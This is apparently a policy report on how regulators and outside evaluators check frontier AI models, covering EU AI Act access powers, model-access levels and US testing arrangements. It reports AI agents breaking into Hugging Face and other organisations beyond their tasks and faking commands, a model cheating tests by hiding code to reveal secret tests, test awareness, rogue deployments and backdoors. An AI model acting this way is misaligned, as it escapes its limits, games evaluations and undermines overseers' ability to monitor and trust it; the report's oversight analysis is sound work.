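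The low scores are partly a result of the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues took from the kind of industry whose methods, according to the workshop, do not fit AI well. This may explain why even the best practices on risk analysis reached only 39%. It does not explain the scores on governance, where the best practices reached 75% and the median was 20%. Most of the companies scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit, although both are standard in other high-risk industries.

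The study graded what companies had written, so a company may do more or less than it promises. It checked whether a commitment was present but not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. The Code also sets a higher standard than most of these frameworks met. For example, large signatories should put someone in charge of monitoring risk who does not also run research or products.

Test results can mislead too. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built a Systemic Risk Index that scores models on the Code's four specified risks, with higher scores for safer behaviour. They ran 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks on 18 models. Because a model may have seen a public test during training, they also reworded each item, altered its tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. They then placed the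 same request in a realistic working situation with invented documents and pressure to finish the task.

Emmerson and colleagues calculated each model's score in two ways, by averaging over all the changed versions of an item and by counting only the worst answer to each item. The second method lowered the scores by 14.8 to 36.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 87.9 to 73.1, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, fell from 72.4 to 35.8. This widened the gap between the two models from about 15 points to 37.

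Some fall in the score is inevitable, since the worst of several answers can never score above their average. But under the Code, testers should match the skill of attackers, and scoring the worst answer arguably comes closer to that. A criminal who gets a refusal will rephrase the question, and needs only one version to work. The realistic settings also affected the models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72 on the original questions and 52 in the working situations, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 86 to 91. A company that tested only with the published questions would have missed both changes.

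Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, graded the answers that needed judgement, and those two companies came top. Human graders who checked a sample of only 96 answers agreed with the AI graders about as often as with each other, so there is no sign that favouritism explains the ranking, though the small sample limits this check. A human rater also found that 17% of a sample of the changed questions, and a third of those on manipulation, no longer tested the same harm.

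The Index mostly measures how readily a model misbehaves, not how much damage it could do. Users can account for potential damage with a slider that sets a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If *s* is the safety score and *c* a measure of general capability, both out of 100, the combined score is *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 scores 80 when *w* is 0 and about 57 when *w* is 0.5, because the formula treats a capable model as more dangerous if it misbehaves. No experiment shows which weight is right, and changing the weight can reorder the models. Emmerson and colleagues found that only 10 of the 21 people who tried the dashboard felt they understood what the scores do not show.

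### Who should check the developer's conclusion

A developer may be right that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but only because the model is not yet capable enough to cause one. This argument gets weaker with every new model, whereas good safeguards would keep working for longer. The best of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored only 34%, so there is little reason to trust a developer's own assessment.

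California faces the same problem with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law as passed has no systematic way to verify compliance, and enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

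Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice. They support letting companies design their own risk management, because companies have most of the expertise, as long as government bodies can check their claims. The resulting evidence would help lawmakers write better rules later. But they conclude that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and that the government must receive enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so any weakness in California's checks may spread.

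Checkers who are both expert and independent are hard to find. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack.

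The Code's rules may allow this arrangement. They require an outside evaluator to be financially independent of the developer, but they also require the developer to give the evaluator enough computing power for the job. Free credits for one investigation can satisfy both rules, but an evaluator that needed the developer's money to stay in business would not be independent. California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, under which the state would certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. Certification could establish that an organisation is competent and has no conflict of interest, but it would not by itself determine who pays for its work.

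Verification by public bodies avoids that difficulty but needs staff. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents, which act with little human supervision, takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments currently struggle to provide. It would make sense for the developer to run most of the tests, since it knows the model best, and for certified outsiders to repeat the ones on which the decision depends. Officials would then have fewer disputed claims to review.

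### Whether the exercise is only paperwork

A sceptic could use much of this evidence to argue that the assessment is pointless. The developer decides which risks to examine beyond the four compulsory ones, writes the scenarios, chooses most of the tests and sets the level of risk it will accept. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a law firm's memo, says the drafters also removed detail from the final Code on what a risk framework should contain, and complains of a lack of clarity. A company that had already decided to sell a model could probably produce a complete file to support the decision.

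The Model Report commits the company in writing to claims that other people can test, because it must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Suppose Heron's developer writes that release is safe because attackers get past the safeguards at most 5% of the time, and researchers then get past them half the time. The AI Office could point to the failed condition without having to prove that Heron will disable a hospital, and the Code would require the company to update the report and reassess the risk.

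Many specialists also think that assessment reduces risk. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers could take. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 86% agreed that risk assessment before release is effective, and 62% to 87% said the same of outside audits before release. These are opinions, given before anyone had used the Code. No study has yet compared the harm done by models that went through a full assessment with that done by models that did not.

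Someone competent also has to read the file. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more random test samples, which would let its staff see whether a model failed a dangerous task or the testers gave up too early. If nobody asks for the samples, the staff will struggle to tell a careless report from a careful one.

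## What access to a model means, from queries to weights

An official who wants to check a developer's account of a model needs access to the model itself or to the records behind it. What the official can find out depends on the kind of access the developer grants.

### Inspection and use

Inspection access is for learning about a model, while use access is for working with it. Suppose the developer of an imaginary model, Heron, shares it with two outsiders a month before release. Westland's regulator receives it to test whether it can disable a hospital. A bank receives it to look for security holes in its own systems before criminals have the same tool. The bank needs a version that works well and has little reason to care how the developer trained it. The regulator may want a version without safeguards, the developer's earlier test results and an hour with its engineers.

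OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, is an example of use access. It vets security researchers and gives them more permissive models for defensive work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of permission to use AI, from simple teaching models that anyone may download to frontier systems for vetted organisations. It treats access for auditors as a separate class that cuts across the tiers.

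Access for testing can be hard to distinguish from access for use, because a model without safeguards is as useful for an attack as for a test. The problem is greater when the tester is an intelligence agency, which has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

### The levels of inspection access

Specialists usually sort inspection access into black-box (the tester sees only what goes in and comes out), grey-box (a partial view of the inside) and white-box (a full view), but they disagree on where the boundaries are. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts certain signals from inside the model as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to a company's logs and its instructions to the model, without any view of the model's internals.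 A rule that promised a regulator "grey-box access" could mean either, so it is safer to list what the regulator may see.

A tester with ordinary query access sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer would. This shows how the model will respond to the public, including whether a cleverly worded request gets past the safeguards. But the tester cannot tell whether the model is unable to do something dangerous or is refusing to do it. The risk to the developer is fairly low, though someone who collects enough answers can use them to train a copy of the model.

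At the next level, the tester queries the model with its safeguards off. The developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and switches off the classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers. The tester can then see what the model could do if an attacker defeated its safeguards. In the Heron example, the release decision depended on how often attackers get past the safeguards, and a tester with both versions can check the claimed rate directly. However, the transcripts may contain working instructions for an attack, and a dishonest tester could misuse the unrestrained model.

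A tester may also see the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. This can show why a model failed or misbehaved. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Developers guard this text closely. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes only thirty raw excerpts because OpenAI limited the number to protect its intellectual property.

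A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a tester who can read these probabilities needs fewer attempts to measure what the model will do. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question about a pathogen 20% of the time. Asking it 100 times gives an estimate that is typically off by about four percentage points, while the probabilities show the 20% at once. The drawback is that probabilities can also help an outsider work out the model's size and design. Testers with deeper access can read the activations, the values that the model's artificial neurons take while it works, which may reveal that a model is lying when its answer looks honest.

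Fine-tuning is further training on examples the tester chooses. It lets the tester see what the model would do after someone modified it, which reading alone can't show. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or download the weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A tester's own fine-tuning data and methods would be valuable to a criminal if they leaked.

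Full access to the weights lets a tester look for behaviour that appears only under conditions nobody thought to try, such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. *AI Integrity* (2026) finds that methods which examine the weights can often detect backdoors that queries miss, although a complete audit of a model with hundreds of billions of weights is expensive. Full access also creates a risk that someone steals the whole model, which nobody can undo. But a tester does not always need a copy. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can let outsiders run these analyses through an API, or on its premises, while the weights stay on its own servers. As of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

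Even a perfect examination of the weights would not show what the developer knew, how it uses the model internally or whether the tested version is the one it sells. A tester needs documents, code and access to staff to find that out. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded from this that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running on their own without people's knowledge, as its *Progress Report* (2026) explains. Tests of the models alone could not have supported that conclusion, since it depends partly on how closely each company watches its agents.

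The Hugging Face investigation shows the value of access to staff. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth to nine of its researchers. OpenAI first gave them sets of transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they questioned how complete these were, it supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. But they could not query the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked.

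### How much the deeper levels add

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who can only send queries try few inputs, bring their own biases to choosing them and may misjudge what caused an answer. They wanted auditors to be able to examine models' internal workings and know how developers had built them. Later work has mostly supported the claim that queries are not enough, but has complicated the assumption that more access is always better.

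The most direct measurements come from Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied each probe's size, its number of queries and how much of the audited model it could access.

In one audit, researchers tested whether probes could detect lies told by four open-weight language models, which were instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive. They scored each probe on how reliably it ranked a lie above an honest reply, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given no activations reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. Probes also given activations from one layer, the one nearest the output, reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. On average, each further layer added 0.01 or less.

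The same probes did worse on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the lie was a model changing its usual answer under pressure from a harmful request, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance, and more access to the model made them worse. The probes had probably learned to detect only one kind of lie, so a regulator who bought such a lie detector would have to ask which kinds it was trained on.

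The other two audits differed on whether extra queries or inside access helped more. One measured whether a model treats two groups differently. Extra queries helped far more than inside access, because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's answers. The other tried to detect a developer who secretly substitutes the model's answer to a different question. A probe that saw only the final yes-or-no answer scored 0.5 however many queries it had, and access to the model's inner layers raised the average to about 0.7. Both experiments used tiny purpose-built models, and none of the three audits tested for a dangerous capability such as hacking.

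Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, queries and computing power can sometimes replace one another, so a company that refuses one might offer more of another. But Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors to stay very hard to find through queries, even for a tester who has the complete training data. These positions are compatible, because substitution can work when the evidence is already in the model's answers but fails when somebody may have hidden it. Regulators are likely to care most about cases where evidence may have been hidden.

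### Why developers hold back, and the RUSI matrix

Developers object that deep access exposes trade secrets and sometimes personal data. An evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, even unintentionally. Staff must also supervise the testers, often while the company is rushing to release the model. In the worst case, the model itself can leak. Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023, and soon afterwards the full model, including its weights, was on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

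*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the fullest attempt to match these worries with precautions. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published it, and Google supported the project. It draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on 39 experts in all, including people from frontier developers, evaluation organisations and governments. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. The paper covers independent evaluators' access to closed models, but not access by regulators and police.

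The rows of the resulting Access-Risk Matrix are kinds of access, from ordinary queries to the computers that run the model. Its columns are seven security risks, such as theft of the model and accidental exposure, plus "weaponisation", the use of the model to cause real harm. Most cells contain a rating and a short explanation. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, a medium rating means the access helps appreciably, and a low rating means it contributes little.

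A separate table lists safeguards by risk, so a reader who wants the precautions for a given kind of access has to look up its main risks and then the safeguards for each. The table below does this for risks rated "high".

| Kind of access | Risks rated high | Main safeguards for those risks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Bypassing the safeguards | Time-limited testing; agreed rules for disclosing weaknesses |
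| Reading activations or weights | Theft; accidental exposure | Secure enclaves (sealed areas of a chip); no exports; session logs; staff screening |
| Changing the model, including fine-tuning | Manipulation; bypassing the safeguards; weaponisation; access that outlasts the test | Isolated fine-tuning; vetting of testers; passwords that expire automatically |
| System settings | None | – |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the model; accidental exposure | Need-to-know approval; privacy techniques; secure handling |
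| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling; duty to report incidents |
| Connected tools | Access that outlasts the test | Automatic expiry; checks when the work ends |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the test | Hardware security keys; monitoring for unusual activity; automatic expiry |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the riskiest form of access, because a tester could plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Yet their table of safeguards has no entry for manipulation. The closest is isolated fine-tuning, which they list under bypassing the safeguards. They call their risk ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their examples did not involve evaluators.

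A government can therefore use the matrix as a checklist to adapt. A state agency may protect secrets better than a small evaluation company, or it may be a more attractive target for foreign spies. The workshops did not cover this question.

The developers' case is strongest against handing over weights, because a mistake there cannot be undone, and much weaker against the middle levels of access. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer fine-tuning, word probabilities and detailed accounts of their own tests, using existing safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their classifiers and details of known weaknesses, so that officials could attack them more precisely.

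### The limits of what a tester can show

The simplest limit on access is time. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, well short of the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but seldom enough to design a test for the new model or repeat one that went wrong.

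If testing starts earlier, the developer is still changing the model, so a tester with 20 days may spend them on a version that differs from the one released. OpenAI avoided this in June 2026 by giving METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but developers usually finish a model shortly before releasing it. Testers could examine an early version at length and then repeat the most important tests on the final one.

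Hurel and colleagues recommend safeguards against theft that include session logs and reviews of testers' queries, but these also show the developer what the testers are looking for. The company could then train its next model to pass the tests, or learn which weaknesses a government knows about. Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne argued in 2025 that good outside evaluation of a company's private model requires privacy for both the company and the evaluators. Secure enclaves may eventually provide this, but Charnock and colleagues say such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to use.

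The hardest limit is the model's own behaviour. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by hiding code in its submissions to reveal the secret tests. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so the outside check depended partly on the developer's own figures.

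METR also saw the model reason about its test environment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and if it doesn't mention the test, that is little evidence that it hasn't recognised it. Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports. The newer model may be worse at noticing tests, or it may notice them without writing that down. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that test awareness limits what its alignment evaluations can show, and said that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

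METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it. If later models appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test could not settle whether they had, because the evidence is in the company's internal systems.

Finally, a tester may not be free to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

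## Who must open a model to the state, and on what terms

When METR examined OpenAI's models, OpenAI decided much of what METR could see and publish. Britain and, for most purposes, the United States are in a similar position because they rely on agreements with developers. The European Commission, by contrast, has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents and access to a model, and to fine a developer that refuses.

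| | EU AI Act | US Executive Order 14409 | Agreements with CAISI and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Commission needs information to check compliance, or is investigating a systemic risk | A developer offers a model, and the NSA director judges it against a classified cyber threshold | A developer signs an agreement |
| Timing | By a deadline the Commission sets, in practice usually after release | Up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners | Before or after release |
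| Depth of access | Up to the level of the developer's own staff, including weights | Not specified | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Who tests | The AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints | The federal government | CAISI or UK AISI |
| Secrecy | Evaluators must protect trade secrets; the Commission can have the developer's logging switched off | Classified tests; confidentiality and non-disclosure terms | Set by each agreement |
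| Penalty for refusal | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | None |

The EU has the stronger right of access but will usually exercise it after people have started using the model. American and British officials may see a model earlier, but only if its developer agrees.

### Articles 91 and 92

The European Commission's *Article 91* page describes the milder of the two EU powers. The Commission may ask a developer for the documents the AI Act already requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The 60-member scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

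Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds: checking compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, and investigating a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. Only the first ground requires officials to request information before testing. If the panel warned that a model could disable hospitals, the AI Office could evaluate the model without making that request.

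Before using either power, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. According to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers to start with informal technical discussions and reserves its formal powers for cases where those are not enough.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but the current text of Article 101 applies the 3% maximum to refusals too.

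Neither article mentions questioning a developer's staff, which was an important part of METR's work at OpenAI. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, as opposed to models. These include any system that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The AI Office might therefore learn about a model by investigating a chatbot built on it.

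### The same access as the developer's staff

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted 13 days before its powers began.

Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission may ask for API access, internal access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while an evaluator is using it. Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The regulation does not mention fine-tuning or the raw chain of thought, but a developer's researchers normally have both, so the Commission could ask for them under this phrase.

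The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. A request for the weights would be hard to justify if evaluators only wanted to know whether customers could get past the safeguards, since they can test that with ordinary queries. Each decision must also specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. Article 2 does not settle whether evaluators could take a copy of the weights or would have to work on the developer's servers. Developers will probably contest that point, since RUSI's researchers rated the risk of theft from access to the weights as high.

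The Commission can set minimum standards for speed and capacity, and the developer must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. Suppose the AI Office doubts the claim that attackers get past the safeguards of Heron, the imaginary hacking model, at most 5% of the time. It could demand access to the public version and a version without safeguards for 20 working days, with capacity for 100,000 queries a day. If the developer then allowed only 500 queries a day, it would be in breach despite granting access.

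A developer can learn from its logs what a government is looking for. Article 2 therefore also lets the Commission require the developer to disable any logging that could record the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. But RUSI recommends session logs as one protection against theft, so a developer might have to expose its weights and switch off the record that would show who had copied them.

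Article 3 concerns the independence of outside experts, which is hard to secure because the people who know frontier models best often work with the companies that make them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and whether the two have had contracts over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify anyone. The Commission would have to take account of METR's free computing credits from OpenAI before choosing METR to evaluate an OpenAI model. Rejecting everyone with such ties would leave it few people to choose from. Christoph describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as thin.

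A developer may object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This makes it hard for a developer to delay an evaluation by challenging each expert. Experts must protect trade secrets and maintain security procedures throughout the appointment. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's conclusions, but a developer would not have that right over these experts' conclusions, because the experts owe their duties under EU law.

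Under Article 4, the Commission finds experts through a public call and may keep a standing list. It may also hire them under the EU's general financial rules or appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which is probably quickest. Panel members serve for two years, and most work in academia, according to the European Commission.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August.

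Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, independent outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It asked for those summaries and for an account of how the companies comply with copyright law.

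Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A company that talks to the Commission early may therefore avoid a formal demand, which gives developers some incentive to take part in informal talks.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Elsewhere in the Act, where the AI Office supervises AI systems, a company need not answer a "simple" request, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction and obliges a model's developer to supply the information. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

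By then the Commission had more urgent security incidents to deal with. In July OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic had said that its models hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Just before the Commission's powers took effect, The Financial Express reported that both companies had briefed it. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient.

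Accounts differ on when the AI Office began to ask about the incidents. Press reports date the requests to October. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told journalists in Lisbon that specific questions had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November. She said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

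The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

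In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but they would not give the AI Office deeper access, because the implementing regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers before it opens a case.

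### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The companies' best defence may be that the EU AI Act did not apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the incidents the first test of the Act's limits. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to say that an agent's escape from a test counts as putting it into service.

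An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Some headlines suggested a broader claim.

The exemption depends on the stage the model has reached, and an escape does not obviously change that stage, though the comparison is intuitive. Oddly, the Commission's position also implies that the AI Office would have had no power to ask about the same model if it had attacked only an Australian company with no European customers, even though the model would have been just as dangerous.

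A second argument does not depend on the escape. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models with systemic risk, and Article 55 requires developers of such models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems the stronger argument because the duty applies to companies already subject to the Act, but a court would still have to decide whether it covers the development of an unreleased model.

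The facts may also differ between the two OpenAI models involved. The Next Web reported that one was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale when it took part in the attack, the exemption would be hard to apply to it. The other model, which had the larger confirmed role, was for internal research only.

Whether the state can inspect a model before release matters because the tests that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities mostly happen then. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the gap in oversight at this stage is structural. OpenAI noticed the misbehaviour about two months late, through an unrelated outage, and the public knows about it because two companies chose to disclose it. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones, and wants the Commission to clarify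 how developers should report incidents in testing. In practice OpenAI and Anthropic have been sending reports, so the more pressing question may be what the AI Office can do after it receives one. OpenAI had deactivated its internal model by the time METR arrived, and nobody can evaluate a model once the developer has deleted its weights.

### Staff at the AI Office

A right to see everything an employee can see is useful only to an office whose staff can understand what they see. Before its powers began, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies, McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

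If all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The same staff must now read replies from more than 30 companies and safety reports on each new frontier model. METR's investigation of a single incident at OpenAI took three people six days.

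The AI Office can also call on the scientific panel and on Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it appointed as lead scientific adviser. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office has also opened a secure channel through which company employees can report violations. This channel could be important because an employee can tell officials which internal model to ask about.

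Critics in the EU still doubt this is enough. In November civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers say about their computing use and test results. The AI Office has the legal power to check these claims but too few staff to do it often.

### The American order and the August framework

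In the United States, Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, with the threshold that the NSA's director uses to identify covered frontier models. Agencies had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access before release.

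The text in the Federal Register allows the government access for up to 30 days before a developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", the companies and organisations that the government helps to select for early access. The period may therefore end well before public release. The order does not specify whether officials may see weights, internal reasoning or a version without safeguards. It calls for rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and how the government may use the model, but it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer that wants to hold officials to those rules needs a separate agreement.

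Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for foreign governments to learn what the NSA can detect, and for developers to train a model to score just below the line. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats all companies alike. The threshold concerns only hacking, so it does not cover a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. The EU's Code, by contrast, has developers assess four kinds of risk for every model in the class.

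The framework, which the White House completed in early August but did not publish, leaves out open models. This is a serious omission, because nobody can recall published weights, so only a review before release can prevent harm from an open model. A voluntary framework would probably have missed many of these models anyway, because the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models and have little reason to show them to the NSA first.

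### Testing by agreement

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI predate the order, as do the UK AISI's agreements. Each binds only the company that signed it.

The order created a second channel alongside these agreements, led by the treasury secretary, the war secretary acting through the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA. They consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, among others. An intelligence agency has more hacking expertise and better facilities for secret work than a standards body. But it could also use the models itself, so limits on how the government may use what it receives matter more in this channel than in CAISI's.

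UK AISI has no power to require developers to give it access to their models. Its access depends on the developers and, because most of them are American, on the US government. Britain's AI minister has declined to promise that this access will continue.

### The Secure AI Act

The Secure AI Act (S.5061), a bill before the US Senate, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before releasing it. The order instead lets companies choose whether to offer access, up to a maximum of 30 days before release.

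If the bill means calendar days, the NSA would have about 15 working days. That is longer than the week outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but shorter than the 20 days in the EU's Code. A duty to give access does not by itself let the agency block a release, but the House bill by Gottheimer and Lawler would generally give it that power.

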